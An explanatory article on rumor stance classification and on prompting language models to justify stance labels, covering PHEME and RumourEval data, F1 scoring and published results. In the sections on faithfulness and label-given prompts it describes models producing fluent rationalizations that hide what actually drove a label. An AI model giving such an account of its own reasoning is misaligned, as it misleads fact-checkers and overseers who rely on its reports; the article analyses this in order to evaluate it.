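# Using language models to explain the stance of posts in fact-checking and rumor detection

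## What does it mean for a post to support, deny, question or comment on a rumor?

Rumor stance classification is the task of identifying, for each post in an online conversation, the author's position on whether a rumor is true. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, developed it in the 2010s, hoping to help journalists and emergency services cope with breaking news on Twitter. Early systems returned only a label. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can also give a written reason for the label, and researchers now study how good those reasons are.

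A rumor can be true or false. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) defines a rumor as a "circulating story of questionable veracity" that looks credible, is hard to check, and makes people skeptical or anxious enough to want the truth. Of the 330 rumor conversations in the study, 159 were about rumors that turned out to be true, 68 were about false ones, and 103 were about rumors that stayed unresolved.

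A claim is a statement whose truth is in doubt, and it is usually the first post of a conversation. A thread is the claim and all direct and indirect replies to it. Veracity is whether the claim is true, false or unverified, and stance is a post's position on the truth of the claim. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection*. A claim c has replies t₁, …, t_T, and each reply tᵢ has a stance pᵢ. Stance detection maps the claim and its replies to the stances p₁, …, p_T. Rumor detection then maps the stances to a veracity label y, for which they add a fourth value, "non-rumor", for ordinary posts. A mislabeled reply therefore also gives rumor detection bad evidence about the claim.

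### The four labels

*SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) gives the definitions that later work has kept. Suppose someone posts "The Harbor Bridge has just collapsed."

- Support: the author backs the truth of the rumor. "I'm on the quay and half of it is in the water."
- Deny: the author rejects the rumor as false. "No it hasn't, I drove across ten minutes ago."
- Question (many papers write "query"): the author asks for evidence about whether the rumor is true. "Who is reporting this? Is there a photo?"
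- Comment: the author responds without clearly helping to settle the matter. "I always hated that bridge."

Many real replies don't fit this scheme well. "Was anyone hurt?" is a question, but it doesn't ask for evidence about the collapse, so it counts as a comment under the definition, even though its writer seems to believe the rumor. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that comments often express implicit support, because not disputing a claim is a weak sign of agreement. Sarcasm causes a different problem, since a denial can open with a word of agreement, as in "Sure, and the tunnel has turned to cheese."

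Replies to other replies are even harder to label. Derczynski and colleagues give an example from the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney, in a thread that opens with a post reporting gunmen, hostages and ISIS flags on display. One user asks the poster how she knows it is an ISIS flag and whether she can confirm it. Another answers that user, "no she can't cos it's actually not". The correct label is deny, but a system could hardly work that out without the earlier posts about the flag.

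A post's stance toward the rumor can differ from its stance toward the post it replies to. Zubiaga and colleagues had annotators record both, and they warn that adding up who agrees with whom along a chain of replies does not reliably give the last person's view of the rumor. *RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019) describes how this difference misleads people as well as machines. A reply that reads "absolutely!" looks like support, and a careless annotator will mark it as support even when it answers a post that denied the rumor. To guard against this mistake, Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues made would-be annotators of Reddit threads pass a quiz of 51 test questions.

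Even so, people often disagree about these labels. Zubiaga and colleagues found that individual annotators matched the majority judgment 81.1% of the time for posts that started a thread and 62.2% for replies. On the Reddit threads of Gorrell and colleagues, agreement was 78% overall but 67% for supporting posts, 64% for questions and 63% for denials, so disagreement was greatest on the most informative labels. Shehata, Cohen and Clarke (2024), in *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models*, concluded from reading the replies that some do not belong to a single category, and in one experiment they let the model assign several labels. This matters for explanations too, because a model can write a sensible defense of a label that a third of human readers would not have chosen.

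### Sentiment, opinion and evidence

Stance is easy to confuse with sentiment, which is emotional tone. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by the presence of a target, since stance is always a position on something in particular. If the rumor is that a bridge fell, the post "This is horrible, there are people in the water" is negative in tone but supports the rumor, while "Relax everyone, the bridge is fine :)" is cheerful but denies it.

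Much research on stance concerns opinions about topics. Pangtey and colleagues give examples with targets such as the legalization of abortion or the feminist movement, and the labels are favor, against and none. A rumor is a statement of fact, so stance toward it depends on whether the post's author thinks it is true, not on whether the author likes it. Qazvinian, Rosengren and colleagues (2011), in *Rumor has it*, illustrate this with the rumor that the American politician Sarah Palin was getting divorced. A person's opinion of Palin is separate from whether they believe the rumor, and her admirers and critics could both reject it. A model that has learned to detect political attitudes could therefore misclassify hostility toward the person in a rumor as belief in the rumor.

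Fact-checking systems often use another relation, whose labels are easily confused with the stance labels. They decide whether a piece of evidence, such as an encyclopedia article or an official record, supports or refutes the claim, regardless of what the author of the evidence believed. A traffic log that shows cars crossing the Harbor Bridge at noon refutes the claim that it collapsed at eleven, although nobody wrote the log to deny anything. A post that says "I don't believe a word of this" denies the claim but offers no evidence to refute it.

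Zubiaga and colleagues annotated stance separately from the evidence each post offered, if any: first-hand experience, a link, a picture, a quotation or reasoning. Across the tweets, stance and evidence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. So a count of denials is mostly a count of opinions, some of them well informed. Such a count is attractive because it is fast. Gorrell and colleagues treat rumor checking as a special case of fact-checking, marked by time pressure and by the way users react to each other. In the first hours of a breaking story, these reactions may exist before any reliable document does.

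### Where the task came from

People first assigned these labels to tweets by hand. In *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013) studied Twitter after the Chilean earthquake of February 2010. They chose seven news items that reliable sources later confirmed and seven rumors that proved false. For each, they gathered between 42 and 700 distinct tweets and recorded whether each tweet affirmed, denied or questioned the item. Around half of the tweets about the false rumors denied them, while very few denied the true items. This suggested that users' reactions could reveal which rumors were false.

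In *Reading the riots on Twitter*, Procter, Vis and Voss (2013) studied 2.6 million tweets from the English riots of August 2011. They coded tweets about rumors as claims, counterclaims, appeals for more information or reactions, which are earlier names for support, deny, question and comment. Qazvinian and colleagues had meanwhile made an early attempt to automate this kind of labeling. They collected more than 10,000 tweets that matched searches for five rumors and trained a classifier to separate users who endorsed a rumor from those who denied it, doubted it or stayed neutral.

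The field still relies on data from PHEME, a three-year EU-funded research project that started in 2014 and aimed to judge the truth of online claims as they spread. Journalists followed nine news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash, and picked out the rumors. Crowdworkers then labeled the 4,842 tweets in the 330 threads that Zubiaga and colleagues analyzed. Their findings were less encouraging than those from Chile. While a rumor was unverified, users tended to support it whether it was true or not. Denials (with questions counted among them) outnumbered supporting posts only for false rumors, and only after a correction had appeared. The Chilean counts do not separate posts made before a correction from those made after it, so some of the denials there may have come from people repeating what others had already reported.

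Denials are still more common under false rumors than under true ones. Based on the counts Yang and colleagues publish for their English Twitter test set, denials make up about 12% of the posts under false rumors and 6% of those under true ones. In their sample from Weibo, a Chinese platform, the shares are 17% and 7%. A difference of that size helps in judging a rumor across hundreds of replies, but is of little use in a thread with ten.

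RumourEval is a competition, or "shared task", built on the PHEME data, in which organizers publish data and teams submit systems. In 2017, Derczynski and colleagues released 297 threads for training and 28 for testing. Teams could predict the stance of each post, the veracity of each rumor, or both, and eight teams entered the stance part. Gorrell and colleagues ran a second edition in 2019, which received 22 submissions. They added Reddit discussions and tweets about natural disasters, bringing the total to 8,574 labeled posts.

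There was no third edition, but researchers who test language models still use the data. Most of the events date from 2014 and 2015 and were widely reported, so a model's training text may include the outcome of a rumor. Shehata and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment with GPT models can count as free of outside information. This matters most for predicting veracity, because the model may have memorized the answer. It matters less for stance, though information that a rumor was false could still bias how the model classifies an ambiguous reply.

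### Scoring an unbalanced task

Most replies to a rumor just comment on it. In the English Twitter test set of Yang and colleagues, an extended version of RumourEval data, 3,583 of 5,413 posts (66%) are comments and only 8% are denials. A program that ignored its input and always answered "comment" would therefore label about two-thirds of the posts correctly.

Researchers use F1 scores to expose the weakness of a program that labels every post "comment". For each label, precision (P) is the share of posts given the label that deserve it, and recall (R) is the share of posts deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). For "comment", this program has a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.80. It finds no supporting, denying or questioning posts, so its F1 on each of those labels is 0.

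Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels, (0.80 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.20. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so every post counts equally. When each post has exactly one correct label and the program gives exactly one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy, here 0.66. A reader who sees only the micro-F1 might think the program is a mediocre classifier, even though it gives every post the same label.

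The 2017 competition ranked stance systems by accuracy. Always answering "comment" scored 0.741 on its test data, and four of the eight teams did worse than that. The winner reached 0.784. In 2019, when about 80% of the test posts were comments, Gorrell and colleagues switched to macro-F1, which cut the score for always answering "comment" to 0.22. In a more recent comparison by Yang and colleagues, BrLSTM, an older neural network, had a micro-F1 of 0.660 but an F1 of zero on denials. It correctly identified no denials, so it could not have shown a fact-checker which rumors people were disputing. Macro-F1 and the separate score for "deny" are the first figures to check for language models too.

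### What an explanation is for

In this field, an explanation is text offered as the reason for a label. Researchers also call it a rationale, reason or justification, and want it for quite different purposes.

In the system of Yang and colleagues, ChatGPT writes a passage explaining the stance of a post. A smaller language model called BERT turns the passage into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses those numbers alongside the ones that represent the post itself. Nobody has to read the passage, so it can be clumsy or odd and still be useful if it makes the classifier more accurate.

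A fact-checker who audits a system wants to know whether it interpreted the reply correctly and whether it can be trusted on the next thousand replies that no person will look at. An ordinary reader who sees a warning on a post wants to know why it is there. An explanation persuades that reader equally well whether or not the label is right. Shehata and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a justification and a confidence score with every label, so that people could understand the choice. They class these justifications as "post-hoc", meaning that they describe the decision after it is made, unlike methods that build the explanation into the workings of the model.

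An explanation of a model's label is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what caused the model to choose that label. Suppose an account named HoaxPatrol answers the bridge rumor with "Sure, and the tunnel has turned to cheese." A model labels the reply "deny" and explains that the author mocks the claim by pairing it with an absurdity. Any reader would find this plausible. But when someone changes the account name to AnnaK and leaves the words alone, the label switches to "comment". The explanation was unfaithful because it did not mention that the name influenced the label. "I chose deny because the account name contains the word hoax" would have been more faithful, but no reader would have found it convincing.

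A rationalization is an explanation built to fit a label that was reached in another way. The explanation about mockery is a rationalization, even though it is correct that the reply is sarcastic and that "deny" is the right label. It can still help a fact-checker read this one reply, because the fact-checker can compare it with the reply itself. It becomes a problem when the fact-checker infers that the system can recognize sarcasm and stops checking its answers. The next day HoaxPatrol posts "Confirmed, we have video of the collapse", and the system again answers "deny" and gives another fluent reason, although this post supports the rumor.

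## How is a language model prompted to justify a stance label?

A prompt is the text that a language model receives and continues. To get a stance label with an explanation, a researcher puts the claim and the reply into the prompt, lists the permitted labels and describes the format of the answer. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written. The written explanation can therefore influence the label only if it comes before the label.

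Let x be the prompt, y the label and r the reason. There are four main designs:

- With a label-first prompt, the model picks y according to p(y | x), the probability of each label given the prompt, and then writes r according to p(r | x, y).
- With a reason-first prompt, it writes r according to p(r | x) and then picks y according to p(y | x, r). The reason can now influence the label, though nothing forces it to.
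- With a label-given prompt, someone else sets y and the model only writes r, according to p(r | x, y).
- With an extractive prompt, r has to consist of words copied from the post. It can come before or after y.

The justification in a label-first answer has the same formula as a label-given answer. The model continues from the word "support" in much the same way whether it generated the word or the prompt supplied it. Label-first prompts therefore share the obvious weakness of label-given prompts.

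A prompt that asks for the label before the reasons can work like one that asks for the reasons first if the model was trained to reason before it answers. Such a model may write a long passage of reasoning, which the user never sees, before it gives the label.

### Label first: the Ottawa thread

*Reinforcement Tuning for Detecting Stances and Debunking Rumors Jointly* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes JSDRV, a system that trains one language model to label stances and another to judge rumors. The stance prompt contains the claim and the posts of the thread. It instructs the model to classify each post's stance toward the claim as Support, Deny, Question or Comment "and explain why", giving the stance before the reason.

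The printed example comes from the shooting in Ottawa in October 2014, when a gunman killed a soldier and then entered the Canadian parliament. The claim is that the University of Ottawa, a five-minute walk from Parliament Hill, "is now on lockdown". The model labeled five replies.

| User | Post | Label | Reason, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My Alma Mater. God." | comment | The user expresses a personal, emotional connection and takes no clear position on the claim. |
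| 2 | "I saw the news from BBC, it is indeed like this." | support | The user confirms what the BBC reported. |
| 3 | "why it is lockdown?" | question | The user wants to know the cause and is not commenting on whether the lockdown is real. |
| 4 | "Because Attack on Parliament: Soldier shot; gunman on the loose." | comment | The user gives a specific cause for the lockdown. |
| 5 | "Yes, and the university is just 2 km from nasty parliament..." | support | The user expresses concern by pointing out how close the university is to the violence. |

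The label for User 5 is defensible because the post opens with "Yes" and treats the lockdown as real. But the reason given for the label leaves out "Yes" and cites only the user's concern about how near the attack was. People can have that concern whether they believe the report of a lockdown, doubt it or have no view on it. User 1's post, by contrast, was labeled a "comment" partly because it was emotional. User 5's reason fits the label "comment" better than the label it was meant to justify.

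User 3's reason is worse because it contradicts the label. Derczynski and colleagues define a question as a post that asks for evidence about whether the rumor is true. According to the model's explanation, User 3 is not addressing whether the lockdown is real, which would make the post a comment under these definitions. The JSDRV prompt names the four labels without defining them, so the model may have used "question" in its everyday sense. By contrast, *EcoLANG* (2025), a paper on simulating social media, includes a stance prompt for PHEME threads that defines all four labels.

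The label for User 4 is also odd next to User 5's. Both posts take the lockdown for granted and add a fact about the attack, and the two reasons don't explain why one is a comment and the other supports the claim. These are only five answers, printed to show the format, and they came from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is small and old by current standards. They can't show how often such reasons fail, only that a model can give a reasonable label and a fluent reason that doesn't support it.

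Some prompts still ask for the label before the justification. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), the model predicts a user's stance after a conversation and must fill in a "stance" field followed by a "reasoning" field. Prompts described as chain-of-thought can also put the label first. In *TruthStance*, Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from the platform Truth Social and tested what they call chain-of-thought prompts. The template they print is for a related task, deciding whether a post contains an argument. It tells the model to reason step by step, but the required format is the verdict, then the word "because" and a brief justification. Unless the model writes out its reasoning before that line, no written reasoning can affect the verdict.

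### Reason first

A reason-first prompt for User 5 could be: "Explain in one sentence what this post implies about whether the university is on lockdown. Then choose support, deny, question or comment." A good answer would be: "The user says 'Yes' in a thread about the lockdown and adds a detail that makes it more plausible. Support." This prompt and answer, like the later ones for User 5, are illustrations and don't come from a paper or a real model. The wording matters as much as the order because it makes the model write about the lockdown before the user's feelings.

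According to *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (2024), researchers first asked a language model only for the stance. Later they added a worked example with its reasoning, or split the task into two prompts, one to draw out background knowledge and one to decide the stance. Two methods from 2024 are more elaborate. Both deal with opinions on topics such as abortion, so their labels are favor, against and none.

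*Stance Reasoner* (Taranukhin, Shwartz and Milios, 2024) treats the reason as a short argument, with a premise that interprets the tweet and a conclusion that states the stance of the tweet's author. One example is a tweet about Hillary Clinton: "She can't even manage her husband and she wants to be @POTUS". The background knowledge is that @POTUS is the US president's account and that Clinton was running for president. The premise is that she manages things too badly to be president, and the conclusion is that the tweet's author is against her.

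To build the prompt, the researchers first drafted several wordings of the task question and had the model LLaMA 65B paraphrase each one 50 times. They kept the version with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model rates a text. Then they added six worked examples, two for each label. All six are tweets that only imply a stance, including one that is sarcastic and another that contains a rhetorical question. A prompt whose examples stated their stance openly did much worse.

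Finally, the model answers five times with some randomness, and the most common label becomes the final one. The share of runs that gave this label serves as a confidence score, so four out of five gives 0.8. Taranukhin and colleagues use low scores to find ambiguous tweets and annotation mistakes. However, four runs that agree on "against" may contain four different premises, and someone still has to decide which one to show the reader.

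Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Stance*, use no vote. They lead the model through six steps and feed the result of each step into the next:

1. Describe the context of the text: its topic, author, audience and social background.
2. State its main viewpoints and intentions.
3. Analyze its language and emotion, including tone and rhetorical devices.
4. Compare the text with each possible stance and give each a probability.
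5. Check by logical inference that the stance is consistent and reasonable.
6. Give the final stance.

The final label is the y that maximizes p(y | S, t, i, v, e, a, l), where S is the text, t is the target, and the other letters are the results of the first five steps. A reader can see where an interpretation went wrong, which is an advantage over a one-sentence explanation. But a mistake in the first step stays in the prompt for all the later ones. The fifth step is also worded too weakly to be a good check, because it tells the model to "confirm" that the stance is consistent and doesn't prompt it to look for reasons to change the stance.

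The third step is a poor fit for rumors. Ma and colleagues designed their method around the relation between emotion and stance. Anger at a politician is good evidence that someone opposes that politician, but alarm about a rumored lockdown is weak evidence that someone believes the rumor. For User 5, the step would direct the model to the words "nasty parliament" and could lead to the same unhelpful explanation that JSDRV's model gave.

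Both 2024 papers report better labels than with plain prompts. This improvement does not always hold for newer models. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* that chain-of-thought prompts scored lower than plain ones on three of four datasets.

Recent prompts that ask for reasoning before the label make more use of the conversation. *MMDS-Bench* (2026), a test of stance detection in social media exchanges, asks the model to describe the parent message (the one that the reply answers), describe the reply, explain how the reply responds to its parent, and then give the label. Its label definitions count mockery and rhetorical questions as disagreement when they signal opposition, and only sincere questions as queries. Another label covers replies with several equally reasonable interpretations, so the model doesn't have to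 justify a definite stance when the reply has no clear one.

EcoLANG also uses a reason-first prompt, but to judge whether a post's author believes the news. The model writes a short reason and then chooses belief, disbelief or unknown. Opinions that assume the news is true count as belief, so User 4's post would probably be labeled belief, although JSDRV's model labeled it a comment. This prompt would be more useful than the four stance labels to a fact-checker who wants to know who believes a rumor, but it doesn't separate doubt from denial, because questions about authenticity count as disbelief.

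### Label given

In LLM-MIL, a 2025 system, Yang and colleagues ask ChatGPT, for example, what the characteristics of "support stance" are in a given post toward a "true rumor" with a given claim. A program can fill in other values for the stance, post, rumor type and claim. Yang and colleagues included the stance in the prompt because they expected the model's own stance predictions to be noisy.

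In the printed example, someone has posted a photo of a soldier receiving CPR and reported hearing four shots. The post to explain is "I was there before the police were". If the program puts "support" in the label slot, a model could answer that a second witness is backing up the report. For "deny", it could answer that the writer claims to have arrived before anyone official and is challenging the poster's account. For "comment", it could answer that the writer talks about their own whereabouts and ignores both the photo and the shots. Each of these illustrative answers has some basis in the post, because a short post can be read in several ways.

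When a prompt supplies the stance label, the model can produce a reason for whichever label it is given, because the stance is already assumed and the model only has to find features of the post that fit. The model might still object that the post shows no such stance, but the prompt includes no instruction to do so and no place for an objection.

Suppose the prompt for User 5's post is: "This post denies the claim that the university is on lockdown. Explain why." The model could answer: "By pointing out that the university is 2 km from parliament, the user suggests that it was too far from the attack to need a lockdown." This sounds sensible, but it ignores the words "Yes" and "just". It also relies on the distance from parliament, which JSDRV's model cited for "support", and a fact that can be used to justify both labels is not evidence for either.

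LLM-MIL's prompt also names the rumor's veracity. With four stances and four types of rumor, there are 16 possible prompts for each post. Yang and colleagues train the system on data that has veracity labels but no stance labels, so during training the stance in the prompt cannot be a human annotator's label for the post. For a new rumor, the veracity is unknown too. Supplying the labels therefore removes errors in the model's own stance prediction but introduces errors from whatever method chooses the labels. This may be tolerable in LLM-MIL, where the explanations go to a classifier, but a person who reads one should not take it as support for the label.

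Prompts that give the label make more sense when a human has already labeled the post and wants to know what evidence supports that label. Another honest use is to have the model argue for every label. In *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the language model writes evidence for four possible stances (support, against, neutral and irrelevant), and a second model learns from all four texts. Comparing the texts might reveal that one of the arguments is strained, which nobody could notice from a single explanation.

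### Copying the words

An extractive prompt for User 5 could be: "Copy the shortest part of the post that shows whether the user thinks the university is on lockdown. If there is none, write 'none'. Then give the label." The model should answer "Yes", then "support". For User 4, it could copy "Because", since people do not explain the cause of a lockdown they don't believe in. Unlike the original reason, this would draw attention to the doubtful label "comment".

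None of the published prompts above has the model justify its label by copying words from the post, although copied words are easier to check than a free-text explanation. A program can check whether the words occur in the post, and a person can judge in a second or two whether they show the stance. If the words do occur there, the model has not invented them, though they may not have caused the label.

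The design works well for posts that state their position but poorly for posts that only imply it. In "Sure, and the tunnel has turned to cheese", copying "Sure" would point to the wrong stance. No phrase in the tweet about Clinton supports the label "against" without the premise that connects it to her fitness for office. A combined prompt could ask the model to copy words from the post and explain in one sentence how they bear on the claim.

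### The rest of the conversation

Even "Yes" is evidence for the lockdown only if User 5 was replying to the claim or to someone who accepted it. If User 5 were replying to a user who had asked, "Isn't the university right by parliament?", "Yes" would confirm only that the university is near parliament. JSDRV's prompt lists the posts in chronological order, so the model can see who replied to whom only where a post contains an @ and a user name. The printed Ottawa thread contains no @-mentions.

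Many prompts contain even less of the thread. *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Rumour Stance Classification* (Li, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, lists twelve stance prompts for Llama and Mistral models. They combine three ways of asking the question with four sets of label names, and each includes short definitions. The only parts of the thread in these prompts are the source tweet and the reply. This is enough for a direct reply such as "No it hasn't, I drove across ten minutes ago", but not for the reply "absolutely!" under a post that denied the rumor, because the model would see only the rumor and the word of agreement.

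LLM-MIL puts a short prefix before each post to record the structure of the thread. For example, "t4 replied t2" means that the fourth post answered the second. However, the printed prompt does not include the text of the second post. Unless the model has received that text elsewhere, it cannot interpret a reply such as "absolutely!". EcoLANG's stance prompt solves this problem by including a place for the thread as well as the post to label, which makes the prompt longer.

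Ameen and colleagues avoid the long prompt by having the model judge each comment only against its immediate parent. They then follow the chain of replies back to the original post, so someone who opposes an opponent of the post counts as supporting it. This rule can't determine whether a reply to a neutral comment supports or opposes the post, so they leave out everything below neutral comments. This excludes much of the deeper conversation, because the share of neutral comments rises from 16% among direct replies to 79% at the sixth level and below.

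The rule is risky for rumors even without neutral comments. Suppose one user denies that the bridge fell and another answers, "You can't know that, you're in Spain." The second user opposes the denial without accepting the rumor, which is the problem Zubiaga and colleagues warned about. This also affects explanations, because the model can explain why the second user disagrees with the first, but not why a program then counts the second user as a supporter of the rumor. Giving the model the claim, the parent and the reply, and asking for the reply's stance on the claim, avoids this inference.

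### Background knowledge can mislead

A reply may refer to people or events that neither the claim nor the thread explains, so adding background seems helpful. Beck and colleagues tested this on four sets of tweets about topics such as face masks and company mergers, with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. They added the tweet author's username, their biography, up to ten of their other tweets, a general description of the topic, or a note on the topic in the context of that tweet. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and notes.

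The general descriptions helped most reliably, raising the average macro-F1 in seven of eight settings (four datasets, with and without examples in the prompt). Surprisingly, the notes on particular tweets, which were more specific, lowered it in all eight, by between 0.4 and 5.4 points, although the effect varied a lot between models. Beck and colleagues found that these notes often contained words that already expressed a stance, and that when the notes made a correct label wrong, the new label was mostly "favor" or "against". Including other tweets by the same user had a similar effect on neutral posts.

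Average scores don't show how many individual labels changed. When GPT-OSS-20B labeled 859 tweets from a 2016 competition, adding the notes corrected 147 labels but made 120 correct ones wrong, while the general descriptions corrected 114 and made 73 wrong. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Kim in which adding excerpts from Wikipedia or web searches lowered macro-F1 by up to 27.9 points, because models tended to adopt the stance of the added text.

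None of these experiments used rumor threads, but the danger is probably greater there. If a prompt includes a fact-check that rates the rumor false, the model could label an ambiguous reply "deny" because of the fact-check, then justify the label by citing only the reply. LLM-MIL's prompt risks this error because it states the rumor's veracity. It seems safer to describe the place and people in a rumor without saying whether it proved true, and to leave out account names such as HoaxPatrol unless a test shows that they help.

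### "Agree" or "support"?

Choosing the label names looks like a minor decision. Li tested it by changing only these words in an otherwise fixed prompt, for example "agree" in place of "support". For the RumourEval data, Li scores the results with wF2, a weighted average over the four labels. F2 resembles F1 but gives recall more weight than precision. Support and deny each count for 40% of the total, questions for 15% and comments for 5%. These are the scores on the validation data, a part of the dataset set aside for such choices:

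| Model | Original words (support, deny, query, comment) | Worst set of words | Best set of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.521 | 0.286 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.584 |
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | 0.381 | 0.281 | 0.761 |

Flan-T5-xl's score doubled when the labels were changed to "confirm", "reject", "question" and "neutral". On another dataset, it output "support" almost every time when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither". Changing the order of the options or using longer labels, such as "agree with the claim", usually mattered less. However, when Li lengthened one good set of labels for RumourEval, Llama 3's score fell by more than 0.2.

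The best scores in the table come from trying many sets of words and picking the best one afterward, so they are higher than a user can expect. Li therefore developed a way to choose the words without labeled data. It measures the kurtosis of the activations of artificial neurons in the model's last layer, which is high when a few values are extreme. The method selects the set of words with the lowest average kurtosis, and 100 unlabeled examples are enough to find it. On the test data, this raised the score of Flan-T5-xl from 0.384 to 0.476 and that of Llama 3 from 0.349 to 0.410, but that of Llama 3.1 only from 0.353 to 0.364.

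Li prompts for labels without reasons, but the wording of the labels affects explanations too. If "agree" and "support" lead to different labels for the same reply, a model that gives its label first will then justify whichever one it gave, probably without mentioning the wording of the options. The wording may also affect the reason itself. In everyday English, "support" can mean sympathy, and JSDRV's model justified that label for User 5 by citing the user's concern. One example can't show whether the word had this effect, but repeating the prompt with "confirm" instead would be an easy test. Each model would need its own test, because the words that worked best for one model in Li's experiments often weren't the best for another.

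## How accurate are the labels, and does asking for a reason improve them?

In tests on RumourEval threads, language models that received no examples labeled roughly 60% of the posts correctly and did badly on denials. These models are old, so newer ones may do better. Adding examples to the prompt usually helps, but asking for a reason improved the labels a lot in some experiments and made them worse in others.

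### Early results on RumourEval

Shehata and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on the threads from the 2017 competition, with no examples in the stance prompts. Choosing among all four labels, GPT-3.5 was right 62% of the time and GPT-4 58%. Both did worse than a program that always answers "comment" (74.1%) and the 2017 winning system, which was trained on the task (78.4%).

A model could find most of the denials and still be less accurate than one that labels every reply a comment, if it reads a position into too many comments. The study scores stance only by accuracy, which can't show whether this happened, but another experiment suggests that it did. When Shehata and colleagues removed the comments and left three labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 77.4% and GPT-3.5's to 65%, compared with 39.1% for always choosing the most common label. GPT-4 could tell support, denial and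 questions apart fairly well once it knew that a reply was one of the three, but it had more difficulty deciding whether a reply took a position at all. Shehata and colleagues rank the 77.4% third among the 2017 entries, but those systems also had to identify comments, and a fact-checker can't remove comments in advance.

Shehata and colleagues print an example in which someone replies to a CBC report on the Ottawa shootings that the news they are watching says something very different, and adds "LOL". GPT-3.5, which could choose several labels here and rate its confidence in each from 0 to 1, gave "deny" 0.8 and "comment" 0.2, citing the disagreement and the mocking tone. The human label was also "deny". A confidence of 0.8 is only informative if labels with that score are right about 80% of the time, and Shehata and colleagues checked the confidence scores for veracity but not for stance.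 They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.8, which makes answers fairly random, so a second run could have produced a different label or score.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues used ChatGPT, with no examples in the prompt, as a baseline for LLM-MIL. On their extended RumourEval data, it scored a micro-F1 of 0.632 and a macro-F1 of 0.505. Its F1 was 0.780 on comments, 0.538 on questions, 0.502 on support and 0.201 on denials. Llama 2, a model from 2023, scored almost the same, with 0.203 on denials. Asking either model to judge the rumor in the same prompt hardly changed the results.

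Systems trained for the task did much better on denials, with LLM-MIL reaching 0.482 and JSDRV 0.476. However, Yang and colleagues also report results on a second test set, which, going by the published counts, contains the same rumors but leaves out 100 threads about posts that are not rumors. On that set, the F1 on denials was 0.218 for LLM-MIL, 0.216 for JSDRV and 0.135 for ChatGPT. Much of the trained systems' success with denials therefore seems to come from threads about non-rumors, which a fact-checker has little reason to look at.

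### Replies in nine languages

*SCRum-9*, a dataset by Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2026), is a broader and more recent test. It has 7,516 pairs of a post and a reply from X, in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The posts relate to 2,156 fact-checked claims on topics including Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. The labels are confirming, rejecting, questioning and commenting, which correspond to support, deny, question and comment. Every reply responds directly to the original post, so the dataset doesn't test whether a model can follow a long exchange.

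Li and colleagues tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models to give the label "first, before any explanation", so the scores measure how well the models do without written reasoning. For comparison, they fine-tuned XLM-R, an older and much smaller multilingual model. They scored all the models with wF2, the weighted average in which support and deny carry 80% of the weight. The table shows the scores on the English replies. The last column also counts a label as correct if it matches the annotators' second choice.

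| Model | No examples | Four examples | No examples, second choice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.570 | 0.638 | 0.676 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 0.503 | 0.574 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek LLM (7B) | 0.445 | 0.504 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.374 | 0.519 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.325 | 0.495 | 0.376 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on RumourEval 2019 | 0.344 | – | 0.419 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on replies written by DeepSeek | 0.543 | – | 0.640 |

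After fine-tuning on RumourEval, XLM-R scored 0.482 on that dataset's own test set but did poorly on new rumors. What it had learned from tweets about a few older events didn't transfer well. Gemma did far better on the new rumors without any training on the task.

XLM-R, the small model, improved when it was trained on artificial replies. Li and colleagues had each language model write ten replies per stance to ten rumors in each language, then fine-tuned XLM-R on them. Trained on DeepSeek's replies, XLM-R did better than DeepSeek itself but worse than Gemma. Using XLM-R would be a cheap way to label millions of replies. But the rumors came from SCRum-9, so XLM-R may have benefited from training on subjects that appear in the test. Also, nobody checked whether the artificial replies expressed the stance the prompt requested.

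In the preprint of SCRum-9, Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) reported that a fine-tuned XLM-R outperformed the large language models, using a different training method that combined artificial replies with unlabeled ones. The published version doesn't repeat this result, and its scores put Gemma ahead, so whether SCRum-9 is evidence for small models depends on the version cited.

Most of the language models did best in English. Mistral scored 0.50 in English but 0.33 in German and Hindi, while Gemma was more even, with scores from 0.48 in Hindi to 0.59 in Spanish. Translating the replies into English usually helped, but Gemma did better with the original text plus four unlabeled tweets and their English translations, which raised its score in Czech from 0.54 to 0.64. A fact-checking organization that works in several languages would need to test a model in each one, because a model that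 scores well in English may score much lower in German.

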